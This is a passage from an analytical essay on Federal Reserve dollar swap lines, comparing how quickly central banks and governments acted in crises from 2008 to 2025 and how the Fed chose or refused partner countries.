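Once a line existed, fewer people had to approve drawings on it. In 2001 the New York Fed normally cleared drawings of up to $200 million or 15 per cent of the line, whichever was larger, with the committee's chair or its Foreign Currency Subcommittee. The limit for the ECB's line was $7.5 billion. Larger drawings went to the full committee, but the chair could approve a drawing of any size alone if there was no time to consult. The ECB's drawing of 12 September did not go through the subcommittee, though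 its later ones did. The Fed did not say why, but the full committee may have approved the first drawing together with the line.

On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman failed, Bernanke sought wider discretion by asking the FOMC to discuss "a temporary authority to use swap lines as needed", according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*. The new lines followed two days later. He also worked out many proposals beforehand with Kohn, Kevin Warsh and Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed. The four could talk in private because Geithner was not on the Fed's Board; a meeting of four Board members would have come under a law on open meetings.

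The Fed consulted other parts of the government about the swap lines of late October. Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of the Bank of Mexico, asked for one at the IMF's annual meeting in the middle of the month, and the FOMC approved it about two and a half weeks later. In between, Bernanke spoke to Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state. He reported that both thought these were the right four countries and that the Fed should probably not add more. Nothing suggests that these conversations took long. The slower pace more likely came from the FOMC's own doubts about lending to emerging economies and about where to stop extending lines. The FOMC also kept closer control of these lines by requiring its subcommittee to approve every drawing.

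The Fed was less independent in practice than section 14 suggests. When it creates dollars for a foreign central bank, they end up in the accounts of commercial banks, and too many dollars there would push the American overnight interest rate below the Fed's target. In 2007 the Fed avoided this by selling some of its government bonds. It could not keep doing so when the swap lines grew to hundreds of billions of dollars, so the Treasury sold a special series of bills and left the proceeds with the Fed. In early October Congress also let the Fed pay interest on the money banks kept with it, which discouraged them from lending that money at lower rates. Sheets and colleagues note that this gave the Fed more room to expand. Ten days after Congress passed the law, the Fed began to remove the limits on the swap lines.

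### What governments did in the same weeks

The American bank rescue needed a law. On 20 September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal asking for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, the day the Fed raised its swap lines to $620 billion, and share prices fell sharply. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, and the House followed on 3 October. By then the Treasury was moving towards buying shares in the banks instead, because that would strengthen them faster. It paid out the first money on 28 October.

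| Measure | Days from Lehman's failure to agreement | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| First new swap lines | 3 | The same day |
| US bank rescue | 18 | First payments to banks on day 43 |
| Euro-area leaders' plan | 27 | French law on day 31, German law on day 33 |
| Swap lines without limits | 28 | The ECB made its largest drawing, $171 billion, on day 30 |
| The IMF's new lending facility | 44 | No country ever borrowed |
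| First G20 leaders' summit | 61 | Further work for ministers and regulators, much of it due by the end of March |

Europe's leaders at first failed to coordinate. On the night of 29 September, Ireland guaranteed the debts of its main banks, about €440 billion, without consulting its neighbours. On 4 October the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Italy met in Paris and promised to support their banks, but they produced no common plan. The idea of a shared rescue fund had already failed because Germany did not want to pay for other countries' banks. The next day the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced a separate guarantee for German savers.

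On Sunday 12 October the leaders of the fifteen euro-area countries met in Paris, with Trichet present, and agreed within an afternoon that each government would guarantee new borrowing by its banks for up to five years and buy shares in banks that needed capital. On Monday Germany announced a package of up to €500 billion and France one of €360 billion. The French law followed on 16 October, and the German parliament passed its own on the 17th.

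This should count as a case of heads of government acting fast. They agreed eight days after the failed meeting of 4 October and 27 days after Lehman failed, a day before the Fed began to remove the limits on its swap lines. The central banks had taken far longer to agree in 2007. But the leaders had a lot of help. The British government had published a similar plan on 8 October, and Gordon Brown, the prime minister, came to Paris to explain it although Britain did not use the euro. Finance ministers of the Group of Seven had agreed on the main principles in Washington on 10 October. The leaders contributed by committing their governments, which officials could not have done.

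The plan was also easy to agree on because each government would spend its own money on its own banks. The leaders only had to adopt similar terms at the same time, so that depositors and lenders would not rush from one country to another. In game theory terms, this was close to a pure coordination problem. Like swap lines, the plan avoided the question of who would pay for whom. The shared fund would have raised that question, on which the leaders had made no progress.

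The IMF's new facility was meant to lend quickly to well-run emerging economies. Sheets and colleagues, who were Fed and Treasury officials, say the IMF created it exceptionally fast after learning that the Fed was about to open lines for four such countries. They suspect that the IMF would otherwise have kept deliberating. They admit that this is speculation, but the timing supports it. No country borrowed from the facility. Its conditions were light, but governments feared that going to the IMF at all would make them look weak.

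The G20 leaders held their first summit in Washington on 14 and 15 November. They agreed on principles for financial reform and a long list of tasks for their ministers and regulators, but not on new money for the IMF. On 2 April 2009, 199 days after Lehman's failure, they met in London and agreed to treble the IMF's resources to $750 billion. Sahasrabuddhe reports a dispute about how well such bodies did. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the international system responded quickly and robustly, while others reply that the IMF had too little to lend and that the G20 did little about it when demand was greatest. The dates support the critics on speed, because the swap lines had been supplying hundreds of billions of dollars for weeks before the first summit.

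### Whether taxpayers' money explains the difference

Defenders of governments can object that this comparison is unfair. The Fed lent for three months at most, to central banks that were almost certain to repay, whereas Congress had to decide whether to spend up to $700 billion on assets that might never recover their value. Legislators ought to take longer over that decision, and they have to answer to voters for any losses.

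Part of this is clearly right, since similar sums carried different risks. Sahasrabuddhe doubts that the swaps were as safe as the Fed believed, because the Fed's only collateral was foreign currency, which might have lost its value in the same collapse that stopped a central bank from repaying. That concern is fair for a small country with a weak currency, but much less convincing for the ECB or the Bank of Japan, which did most of the borrowing.

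The Fed also took large risks quickly, so risk does not explain all of the difference. On 16 September 2008 it agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, a failing insurance company and a far worse borrower than any of the Fed's swap partners. It could act within a day because section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let it lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Truman's proposed line for the IMF would have been much safer but would have had to go through Congress. In these two cases, the time needed depended on who already had the legal power to act and had little to do with the risk to taxpayers.

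Governments could be just as quick when a few people had the power to decide. The Irish guarantee took one night, and parliament passed the law within three days. The guarantee became one of the most expensive decisions in the country's history. The speed of the swap lines also led to political complaints that the Fed had lent vast sums abroad without approval or oversight from Congress or the White House. When a congressman asked Bernanke in 2009 which foreign banks had received the money, he said he did not know, because other central banks had chosen the borrowers.

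The Paris meeting is even harder to reconcile with the objection. The euro-area governments put far more public money at risk than the Fed did with its swaps, yet fifteen leaders agreed in an afternoon and the two largest countries had laws in place within a week. In the autumn of 2007, by contrast, the Fed and the ECB were discussing a safe loan of a few weeks that no parliament had to approve, and they took 119 days to agree on it.

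## Who received dollars in 2008, who was refused, and what that says about speed

In 2007 and 2008 the Fed opened swap lines with fourteen central banks and refused at least seven others. Its choices help test the explanations for speed, because any central bank it refused had to spend its own reserves or try slower lenders. If friendships made at regular meetings made central banks quick, the governors in Basel's inner circle should have got dollars soonest and on the easiest terms. The Fed should have helped wherever American banks had most to lose, regardless of who the governor was, if it was simply protecting the American economy.

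The recipients and refusals in the table come from Sahasrabuddhe. The drawings come from the Fed's later disclosures, compiled in Broz's *The Federal Reserve as Global Lender of Last Resort, 2007-2010* (2015).

| Terms | Central banks | Largest single drawing |
|---|---|---|
| No limit from October 2008 | ECB, Britain, Japan, Switzerland | $170.9 billion, $76.3 billion, $50.2 billion, $13.1 billion |
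| Fixed limit, no further approval | Australia, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Canada, New Zealand | $10 billion each for the first three, $7.1 billion for Norway, none for Canada or New Zealand |
| Fixed limit, approval for each drawing | South Korea, Mexico, Brazil, Singapore | $4 billion, $3.2 billion, none, none |
| Refused | Chile, Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru, Turkey | |

The list of refusals is probably incomplete. An earlier article, *This Time It's Personal* (Sahasrabuddhe, 2022), also counts Hungary and Russia. The Fed has withheld the names of some applicants from the transcript of the meeting where the committee chose the last five partners (*Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008*, 2008). When a member asked who else had applied, Nathan Sheets, who presented the proposals, added that the staff had done everything they could "to discourage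 it".

Sheets told the committee that the staff looked for partners with large, systemically important economies and sound policies, and with problems that a swap line could make a real difference to. These criteria left a lot of room for judgement. Das (2025) still calls the basis for selection unclear in *Federal Reserve Currency Swaps*, a set of Indian research slides.

### Tighter terms for four countries

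The rich countries' central banks could draw on their lines without further approval. Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore could draw at most $5 billion at a time, and an FOMC subcommittee had to approve each drawing. A central bank that wanted its full $30 billion therefore needed at least six approvals. It also had to announce its drawings and explain how it had shared out the dollars.

As a further safeguard, the four countries kept a large part of their dollar reserves at the New York Fed, which could seize them if a central bank failed to repay. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed pointed out that a country about to default would empty its account first. Jeffrey Lacker suggested lending against American government bonds instead, which would have closed this gap. But Donald Kohn thought asking for collateral would cast doubt on the borrowers, and Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed called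 it an insult. Bernanke said it would mean "renegotiating the whole thing from the beginning", and wanted to announce the lines the next day together with the IMF's new facility.

The private talks with the four central banks saved time but left the committee little room to improve the terms. Rosengren remarked that the four seemed to be "a done deal".

The swap lines were mostly insurance. Sheets thought the four countries had enough reserves to cope in most circumstances, and none had immediate plans to draw on them. His better argument was that the IMF could lend only about $250 billion in all. The four lines came to $120 billion, so if these countries had turned to the IMF instead, they might have used up almost half of that total, leaving less for everyone else.

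### What the governors remembered

Sahasrabuddhe interviewed Bernanke, Trichet, King, Shirakawa and Duvvuri Subbarao, who ran the Reserve Bank of India, as well as fifteen deputies, FOMC officials and other staff. Norman and Strong had left letters, but the governors of 2008 used the telephone and email, so she compared the interviewees' recollections with FOMC transcripts and press reports. Her university cleared the interviews in October 2018, so most of them were probably recalling events from about ten years earlier.

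The interviewees described much the same sequence. One governor called another to ask for a swap line, and the two reached an informal agreement, often before their own colleagues knew. Each then sought his committee's approval. Before being asked anything, one former Fed official said how important it is that "you can get your counterpart on the phone". Charlie Bean, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thought that things do get done in the end, but that such arrangements are hard to start quickly without personal trust.

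The transcripts support part of her account. In May 2010 Bernanke told the FOMC that Trichet had telephoned with "a personal appeal" to reopen the expired swap lines, and that King and Shirakawa had called too. His reluctance to renegotiate in October 2008 also fits. But the calls do not show that friendship decided the matter. Someone had to make the request, and Bernanke might well have agreed even if he had not known the ECB's president.

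Her interviews also add detail about the talk between Paul Tucker and Kohn in South Africa in late 2007. The two had become friends largely through meetings in Basel. Tucker sensed that the Fed wanted to act jointly, and they discussed how central banks could appear united while each did what suited its own market. Their friendship got the conversation started, and official talks followed, but Britain did not take a swap line until nine months later because King, the governor, still opposed that kind of lending.

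Several central bankers told Sahasrabuddhe that the closest relationships formed among regular guests at the Basel dinners. Subbarao, who saw this from outside, said that emerging economies had a formal meeting but the rich countries' governors dined by invitation only, and that a few leaders had often settled the main decisions before a wider meeting began. If he is right, the dinners probably help the guests act quickly, but they also leave other governors with fewer people to call.

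Most of the regular guests ran the central banks of countries with large international banks, so they would have been among the first to receive dollars even if they had never had dinner together. Cases where friendship and economic importance predict different outcomes are therefore more useful.

### Mexico, India and Iceland

Sahasrabuddhe mainly compares Mexico and India, which both had economies of about $1 trillion or more. Mexico did not obviously need help. Its banks were net suppliers of dollars to the United States, and its central bank promised to use its own reserves as its "first, second, and third lines of defense". Foreign groups owned most of its large banks, and Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed asked why the Spanish-owned ones could not get dollars through the ECB. Mexico also already had a $3 billion swap line with the Fed, under an agreement linked to the North American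 trade deal.

Mexico also had a central bank governor, Guillermo Ortiz, whom Fed officials knew and liked. When Sahasrabuddhe asked a former FOMC official why some at the Fed had wanted to spare Mexico the stigma of going to the IMF, the official replied, "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties."

Sheets told the committee that India was the next country one could make a case for, but he thought its financial system was less developed than those of the chosen four and less closely tied to the rest of the world. Sahasrabuddhe argues that Subbarao's lack of friends at the Fed also counted against him. He had become governor only that September, and as a former finance secretary he was something of an outsider among central bankers. India did obtain a dollar line from the Bank of Japan, which she credits partly to Shirakawa's regard for Subbarao and his predecessor.

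This comparison is suggestive but doesn't settle much. Mexico borders the United States, and when Fisher spoke up for it, he mentioned national security and economic ties before he praised its central bank governor. Brazil doesn't fit her argument well. Fisher called it "the dodgiest of the lot", and a former Fed employee who had helped run the swaps could not tell her why it got a line. She points to the American banking career of its central bank governor, Henrique Meirelles, but her evidence that this mattered is a guess by a former Brazilian central banker who took no part in the talks.

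There were two good reasons to refuse Iceland. The first was that other central bankers had stopped trusting its governor, Davíð Oddsson, a former prime minister. Trichet telephoned him in a fury after learning that Icelandic banks had been funding themselves through the ECB without its knowledge. King would help only jointly with others and planned to raise the matter at a Basel dinner, so the dinners could evidently spread distrust as well as trust. Sheets gave the second, simpler reason, which was that the line would be too small. Iceland wanted $1 billion or $2 billion and its banks owed about $170 billion, so the line would have covered at most a little over 1 per cent of their debts.

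As with Belgium in 1925, lenders distrusted Iceland because of what they had found out about it. The refusal meant that Iceland got help more slowly. Its three largest banks collapsed in early October, and it reached an agreement with the IMF on October 24, 39 days after Lehman failed. Denmark, Norway and Sweden had received their swap lines a month earlier.

### American banks' money abroad

Broz, a political scientist, has a less personal explanation. He used a probit model, which estimates how likely a yes-or-no outcome is, to look for what distinguished the fourteen recipients from the rest of the world. His main variable was the share of American banks' foreign lending that had gone to each country by December 2007. He counted the euro area as one country.

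| Version of the model | Countries | Coefficient on bank exposure (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank exposure alone | 149 | 0.070 (0.020) |
| Adding economic size, financial size, trade, inflation and reserves | 116 | 0.110 (0.026) |
| Adding banks' dollar shortages as well | 33 | 0.102 (0.031) |

All three estimates are more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Exposure alone gives a pseudo-R² of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the third version, with the other variables at their averages, the probability of a swap line rises from 13 per cent where American banks had claims of $1 billion to 57 per cent where they had $41 billion. These probabilities are more reliable than the coefficients, whose units are unclear. Broz's table gives exposure as a percentage of the world total, but if that were right, even the euro area, with about 24 per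 cent, would have had only a 30 per cent chance in the simplest version.

Low inflation also helped, which supports the Fed's statement that it wanted partners with sound policies. Trade with the United States made no measurable difference. According to Broz, a 2010 study by the economists Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha, limited to emerging economies, had found the same about exposure and trade. Only four of those economies received dollars, so the study could not have separated many causes.

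Broz concludes that the Fed served the interests of the largest American banks, a handful of which made 93 per cent of the country's foreign loans. He notes that private banks elect two thirds of the New York Fed's directors. A milder explanation is that the United States was protecting itself. McDowell (2017), in *Brother, Can You Spare a Billion?*, describes how the United States has for decades lent billions to selected countries alongside the IMF. A foreign bank that can't renew its dollar loans has to sell dollar assets quickly, and American banks that own similar assets or have lent to it then lose money too. Fed officials made this argument at the time. Kohn warned in October 2008 that if the emerging economies had to sell their American mortgage bonds, this would "feed back on our mortgage markets". Sheets and colleagues also stress the danger to the American economy.

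The regression results are consistent with either of these two motives, because a Fed that cared only about the wider American economy would also have favoured the countries where American banks had lent most. Broz admits that nobody can observe the banks' influence directly.

A more serious weakness is that he did not know which countries had asked for a line, so his sample treats a country that the Fed refused the same as one that never applied. Some of the good fit may reflect who applied. In *Drawing the line*, Sahasrabuddhe considered only official applicants, including rejected ones, and argued that work on bank exposure overlooks how political the choice among emerging economies was.

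### New Zealand's easy passage

The decisions on New Zealand and India are hard to explain by American banks' exposure to each country. The banks had less at stake in New Zealand than in almost any other country that asked, but it got a swap line of $15 billion. (*Bankers' Trust* gives $25 billion, but the transcript has the lower figure.) India did not get a line, though American banks had far more at stake there than in several of the countries that did.

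Friendship explains India's case better, but it doesn't explain New Zealand's, since Sahasrabuddhe gives no evidence of close ties between New Zealand's governor and the Fed. The transcript suggests that New Zealand was approved because the staff presented it as one more advanced economy, with the same technical terms as Australia and the Scandinavian countries. Bernanke noted that nobody had discussed it, asked whether anyone had concerns, and passed it without objection. The committee had just spent much of the afternoon on Mexico, which was far more important to the United States.

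This case probably tells us more about speed than the others. Once the FOMC decided to help advanced economies, it could help another without debate. Helping India would have required it to decide where to stop. Thomas Hoenig warned that if a fifth emerging economy applied, "you are going to get three others and not one other". An earlier decision about a type of borrower therefore worked somewhat like a standing arrangement, but only for countries that clearly fit that type.

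Neither exposure nor friendship explains why the Fed waited from September to December 2007 to open its first lines.

### Acting together without agreeing

The governors did not share a diagnosis, although Haas's theory of expert communities suggests they would. Bernanke saw connected dangers to the banks and the whole economy. Trichet at first saw a single episode of panic, and King a correction after years of excess.

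Similar training did not bring Bernanke and King closer. Both were academic economists who had shared an office suite at MIT in the 1980s. Trichet was a career civil servant who had studied Latin and the classics. Yet Bernanke and Trichet agreed that they had to act fast, while King thought they were overreacting. Trichet also got his swap line nine months before King did.

The governors did share a code of conduct. They kept their disagreements private, expected one another to honour informal promises, and mostly saw themselves as outside politics. These habits ought to save time, because a governor could act on a telephone call without waiting for a written commitment. The two sides of a swap line also don't need to agree on what caused a crisis. After Lehman failed, a governor who blamed reckless bankers and one who blamed panic could both see that the banks needed dollars by the next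 morning.

Bernanke's own beliefs may have mattered more than any shared ones. He told Sahasrabuddhe that studying the Great Depression had taught him to be bold in a crisis and cautious at other times. Some of her interviewees thought the Fed would have done less under Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures American bank deposits and worried more about encouraging risk. Sahasrabuddhe presents this as speculation, but it is plausible. If it is right, the speed of the response depended partly on who chaired the Fed.

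### Secrecy and its critics

The private agreements that saved time also kept other people from objecting. Gerald O'Driscoll, formerly of the Dallas Fed, called the New York Fed's conduct "troublesome in a democracy". *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (Perry, 2020) argues that the Fed had no statutory authority to create its network of swap lines. If Perry is right, the Fed saved time by using a power that Congress had never given it. Inside the Fed, Plosser disliked having to ask the State Department which countries were suitable, and Fisher did not want a subcommittee to be able to add more.

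The Fed announced the swap lines but did not name the commercial banks that borrowed from it. According to the journalist Neil Irwin, only two people at each of its twelve regional banks could see the information on its lending to foreign banks. Bernanke defended the secrecy by arguing that naming borrowers during the panic "would have seriously undermined the effectiveness of the emergency lending". Banks would have stayed away for fear of looking weak. The argument is sound, because a bank known to be short of cash may face a run, but it justifies secrecy only while the panic lasts.

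In 2008 Bloomberg asked for the records of the Fed's discount window, and sued when the Fed refused. It won in two courts, and the Fed released the records in March 2011 after the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by a group of large banks. The records showed that foreign banks had taken at least 70 per cent of the $110.7 billion outstanding at the discount window at its peak in October 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, had already forced the Fed to publish details of its other emergency lending in December 2010.

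Many members of Congress were angry. In July 2012 the House of Representatives voted 327 to 98 for a bill to widen audits of the Fed to include its dealings with foreign central banks and its monetary policy decisions. The Senate leader kept it from a vote. Broz finds that Democrats who received more of their campaign money from the big international banks were less likely to support the bill. In his model, a Democrat with no such money had a 58 per cent chance of voting for it, and one who got 1 per cent of their funds from those banks had a 20 per cent chance. The donations may have changed votes, or the banks may have given to politicians who already agreed with them.

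The new law also requires the Fed to publish its discount window loans after two years. This seems a reasonable compromise, since disclosing a loan later doesn't slow the decision to make it, and news of a bank's old difficulties is unlikely to start a run.

The swap lines are harder to scrutinize because the other central banks chose the final borrowers. A Bloomberg headline of December 2011 read "No One Says Who Took $586 Billion in Fed Swaps Done in Anonymity". Outsiders can also see only part of how the countries were chosen. The minutes of the Federal Reserve's October 2008 meeting record that members discussed "the particular countries included", but their arguments became public only when the transcript appeared years later. Protecting rejected applicants made sense at the time, because news of a refusal could have frightened their creditors. That reason is weak now, and without a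 full list of applicants, outsiders can't check whether the Fed applied its criteria evenly.

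## 2010 to 2026: permanent credit lines and doubts about them

The Fed let all fourteen of its crisis swap lines expire on 1 February 2010. By then, foreign central banks owed it less than $1 billion, according to *Central Bank Dollar Swap Lines*, a New York Fed study. Federal Reserve officials reported in March that the closure had caused no strain in markets. Three months after the lines expired, the Fed reopened five of them, and in October 2013 it made those five permanent. The crises since then are a good test of whether a signed agreement saves time, because the same central banks had faced earlier crises without one.

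### One weekend in May 2010

The new trouble came from Greece, whose government had borrowed more than investors thought it could repay. Lenders did not know which European banks would lose money on Greek debt, so they grew wary of lending dollars to any of them. On 27 April the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut Greek government bonds to junk. By May, the New Bagehot Project reports, dollar loans for more than a few days had become very expensive or unavailable in Europe.

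Trichet personally appealed to Bernanke on Saturday 8 May, and King and Shirakawa called him on Sunday morning, although Japan's banks were not short of dollars. Luecke (2010), in *Arrangements for a Videoconference on May 9, 2010*, had already told FOMC members to join a call at 11:15 that morning, and mentioned arrangements for those at the BIS. So some of them were in Basel that weekend, but the governors made their requests by telephone, so the Basel meeting probably contributed little.

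The committee voted unanimously to let Bernanke agree credit lines with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Switzerland, Japan and Canada. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, members wanted the lines to depend on "strong and effective actions" by the European authorities. They also decided to publish the contracts and each central bank's weekly drawings, which addressed some of the complaints about secrecy in 2008. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2010) came out at 9:15 that evening, ten hours after the call began, and the ECB drew its first dollars on Tuesday. The central banks could move this quickly partly because the old contracts had ended only three months earlier and the new terms were much the same.

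European governments agreed almost as quickly. Euro-area leaders met on Friday 7 May, and early on Monday the European Union's finance ministers settled on up to €500 billion in loans and guarantees for governments in trouble. But they had to set up a new company to provide most of it, and the company was not ready to lend until August.

### An open line that few banks used

For the next year and a half, banks borrowed very little through the reopened lines, and in October 2011 central banks owed the Fed only about $2 billion. The Fed charged one percentage point above the overnight index swap rate, which is roughly the average overnight rate that markets expect over the term of the loan. Most banks could borrow dollars more cheaply elsewhere.

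In November 2011, with European banks under more strain, the six central banks cut the margin to half a point. On a loan of $1 billion for 84 days, this saved

$1 billion × 0.005 × 84/360 ≈ $1.17 million.

By December the debt was close to $100 billion. It peaked at $109.1 billion on 15 February 2012, with the ECB owing $89.7 billion of that. The lower price was not the only reason for the increase, because borrowing in the market had also become more expensive. Even so, the episode suggests that a line can be open from the first day of a crisis and do little good if its terms are wrong, and that someone then has to agree on better ones.

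### "Until further notice"

Sheets had proposed permanent lines to the FOMC in November 2009. Sahasrabuddhe recounts that Sheets thought the Fed could easily enlarge an existing programme, but worried about starting again from nothing once the people who had built it were gone. His list included Mexico, but the FOMC left it out when it approved permanent lines four years later.

The Federal Reserve (2013) announced on 31 October that the credit lines among the six central banks would remain in place "until further notice". Any of the six can obtain the currency of any other, but only if both judge that market conditions warrant it. The central banks had therefore agreed on the contract in advance without giving one another a right to the money. The FOMC also formally reinstates the lines every year.

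It had given up such lines before. In 1996 William McDonough, the president of the New York Fed, told the committee that the network left over from the 1960s would need no formal replacement. He spent about a tenth of his time on meetings at the BIS, and he thought the friendships he formed there would let central banks agree on whatever was in their mutual interest. The slow start of 2007 is evidence against this view, since Bernanke and Trichet were in regular contact at the time.

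### March 2020 and March 2023

The coronavirus pandemic was the first severe test of the permanent credit lines. Share prices around the world began to fall steeply on 24 February 2020, and in March companies and investors everywhere tried to get dollars at the same time.

The FOMC met by videoconference at ten in the morning on Sunday 15 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020). At five that afternoon the six central banks cut the margin on dollar loans from half a point to a quarter, as the Federal Reserve's *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity* (2020) states. They agreed to lend for 84 days as well as for a week.

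On 19 March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced temporary lines for nine more central banks (Federal Reserve, 2020). Denmark, Norway and New Zealand could draw up to $30 billion each and the other six up to $60 billion, according to INGSA's *Established US dollar swap lines with foreign central banks* (2020). This was twice the 2008 limit for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. The next day, the Federal Reserve's *Coordinated central bank action to further enhance the provision of U.S. dollar liquidity* (2020) announced that auctions of seven-day loans would be held daily instead of weekly from Monday 23 March.

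Three years later the central banks used the daily auctions again. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and within days customers were pulling money out of Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks. On Sunday 19 March, as the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to its rival UBS, the six central banks announced that daily auctions would start the next morning. They had little to negotiate because they were repeating what they had done in 2020. Banks borrowed less than $1 billion, perhaps because the announcement reassured them or because they already had enough dollars.

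| Crisis | First clear sign | Joint step | Days to the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek debt, 2010 | 27 April: Greek bonds become junk | 9 May: the Fed reopens expired lines | 12 |
| Pandemic, 2020 | 24 February: share prices fall worldwide | 15 March: cheaper and longer loans on the permanent lines | 20 |
| | | 19 March: temporary lines for nine more central banks | 24 |
| | | 20 March: daily auctions | 25 |
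| Bank failures, 2023 | 10 March: Silicon Valley Bank fails | 19 March: daily auctions | 9 |

On these figures, the permanent lines look slower in 2020 than the reopened ones in 2010, and much slower than the response in September 2008, which took three days. Part of the difference comes from the choice of starting date. The 2020 delay is four days instead of twenty if it is counted from 11 March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

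More importantly, the figures measure different waits. In 2010 European banks could get no dollars from the ECB until it drew on its reopened line. In 2020 the lines were open throughout, and a bank that wanted dollars on 24 February could bid at the ECB's next regular auction. The central banks took twenty days to improve the terms of these loans. The improvement still mattered, because a one-week loan does little to reassure a bank that is worried about the next three months. The permanent lines removed the wait for basic help, but better terms still required an FOMC meeting.

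The speed with which the Fed helped the nine central banks without permanent lines is harder to explain. They got temporary lines only four days after the Fed eased terms for the other five, whereas in 2008 the last of them had waited more than six weeks after Lehman failed. In 2009 Sheets had doubted that the Fed would feel bound to help the same countries again if the next crisis came eight or ten years later, but it chose the same nine. It had the old contracts and the old list, which probably spared the FOMC another argument about which countries to include. A recent and detailed precedent was nearly as useful as a signed agreement. Central banks outside the group got something less generous on 31 March, when the Fed offered to lend dollars to foreign authorities that could pledge American government bonds.

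According to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?*, borrowing through the lines peaked at $470 billion in May 2020, with the ECB and the Bank of Japan taking about 80 per cent. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* record that the worst strains in short-term lending had passed by late April. Officials credited both the swap lines and the Fed's domestic lending, whose effects are hard to separate.

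Governments acting alone also moved fast that spring. The US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion on 27 March, 32 days after share prices began to fall. But the European Union's leaders took until 21 July, 148 days after the fall began, to agree on a joint recovery fund, because they had to decide which countries would pay for the others.

### A chair from outside the circle

In March 2020 some observers wondered whether Fed chair Jerome Powell had enough standing with foreign central bankers to do what Bernanke had done. Powell was a lawyer who had moved between government and private equity before he joined the Fed's Board in 2012. Christine Lagarde, also a lawyer and a former finance minister, had run the ECB for only four months. If central banks could act quickly only when their leaders were old friends from the same profession, they should have struggled to do so then.

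They didn't, and even Sahasrabuddhe, the scholar who has argued most strongly for the role of friendship, accepts that Powell's position mattered much less because the lines already existed. The Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's calendar* lists a fifteen-minute call with Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, on 2 March, and a four-minute call with Lagarde. The FOMC met that evening and cut interest rates the next day, so the calls may not have been about dollar loans.

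The test is limited because Powell had by then spent almost eight years at the Fed, two of them as chair, and was already known in Basel. The pandemic was also nobody's fault, so it was as easy to agree on help as after the attacks of 2001. Still, Powell's Fed lent just as readily to nine central banks that had no permanent line. This suggests that signed contracts and a good precedent can replace close friendship if the lender wants to lend.

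Friendship may matter more when there is no prior agreement. Sahasrabuddhe writes that early in 2022, American and European officials were preparing sanctions against Russia while Janet Yellen, by then US Treasury secretary, was still reviewing the details. The president of the European Commission asked Mario Draghi, the Italian prime minister, to settle them with her. Draghi had run the ECB when Yellen ran the Fed, and by evening they had agreed. The story comes from an EU official, and with a war starting they might have agreed that day anyway.

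### Whether the dollars would still come

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and by March European officials were asking what would happen if the Fed refused to lend dollars. About 17 per cent of euro-area banks' funding was in dollars. In Reuters' *Some European officials weigh if they can rely on Fed for dollars*, six people described informal talks about a possible refusal. They thought it highly unlikely and said the Fed had given no hint of one, but four of them said some officials could imagine the administration putting more pressure on the Fed over time.

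George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank noted that the lines have a weak point, because the Fed alone decides on them but the administration can influence it indirectly (BNN Bloomberg, *US Fed backstop fears could threaten US dollar, Deutsche Bank says*, 27 March 2025). The president nominates the Fed's chair and the other Board members, who together hold seven of the FOMC's twelve votes. A column reprinted by CFO India (2025) in June raised the possibility that Trump would demand concessions on Greenland before Denmark's central bank could have dollars. Powell had defended the lines in a speech in April, but his term as chair was due to end in 2026.

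Supervisors took the risk seriously enough to act on it. Cyprus Mail's *ECB supervisors press banks on dollar funding over Trump concerns* (2025) reported that by 15 May 2025 one large European bank had modelled the loss of the Fed's lines for the first time. The bank found that it could keep trading for a long while, but that its new dollar business would suffer badly. Six days later, Reuters' *ECB has no doubt Fed will continue to supply dollars abroad* (2025) reported that Luis de Guindos, the ECB's vice-president, said he was confident the Fed would keep lending. Neither report is strong evidence, because supervisors are supposed to prepare for unlikely events and a central banker who had doubts would be foolish to announce them.

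European officials have also discussed pooling the dollars that central banks outside the United States already hold, according to The Standard's *European officials consider pooling dollars to lessen Fed reliance after Trump shocks*. A pool could cover a small shortage, but its members could not create more dollars when theirs ran out, and in 2020 the ECB and the Bank of Japan together borrowed about $376 billion at the peak. Members might also refuse to share their dollars in a panic, as several central banks refused the BIS's request for deposits in June 1931.

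### The Treasury's swap with Argentina

The US Treasury can also lend dollars abroad, from its Exchange Stabilization Fund of nearly $220 billion. In autumn 2025 it used the fund to offer Argentina a $20 billion swap. Bove (2026), in *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers*, describes Argentina's president, Javier Milei, as an ideological ally of Trump who faced a falling peso and a difficult legislative election. Less than two weeks before the vote, Trump said the United States would not be generous if Milei lost.

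Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 24 September that he was negotiating the swap and fifteen days later, on 9 October, that he had settled it. The Fed took slightly longer in October 2008 to approve Mexico's line after Ortiz asked for it. A government can evidently lend as fast as a central bank when one minister controls the money and needs no vote in Congress. The Treasury differed from the Fed in how it chose the borrower. Fed officials consulted the State Department in 2008 and may have favoured governors they liked, but there is no sign that they made a line depend on an election.

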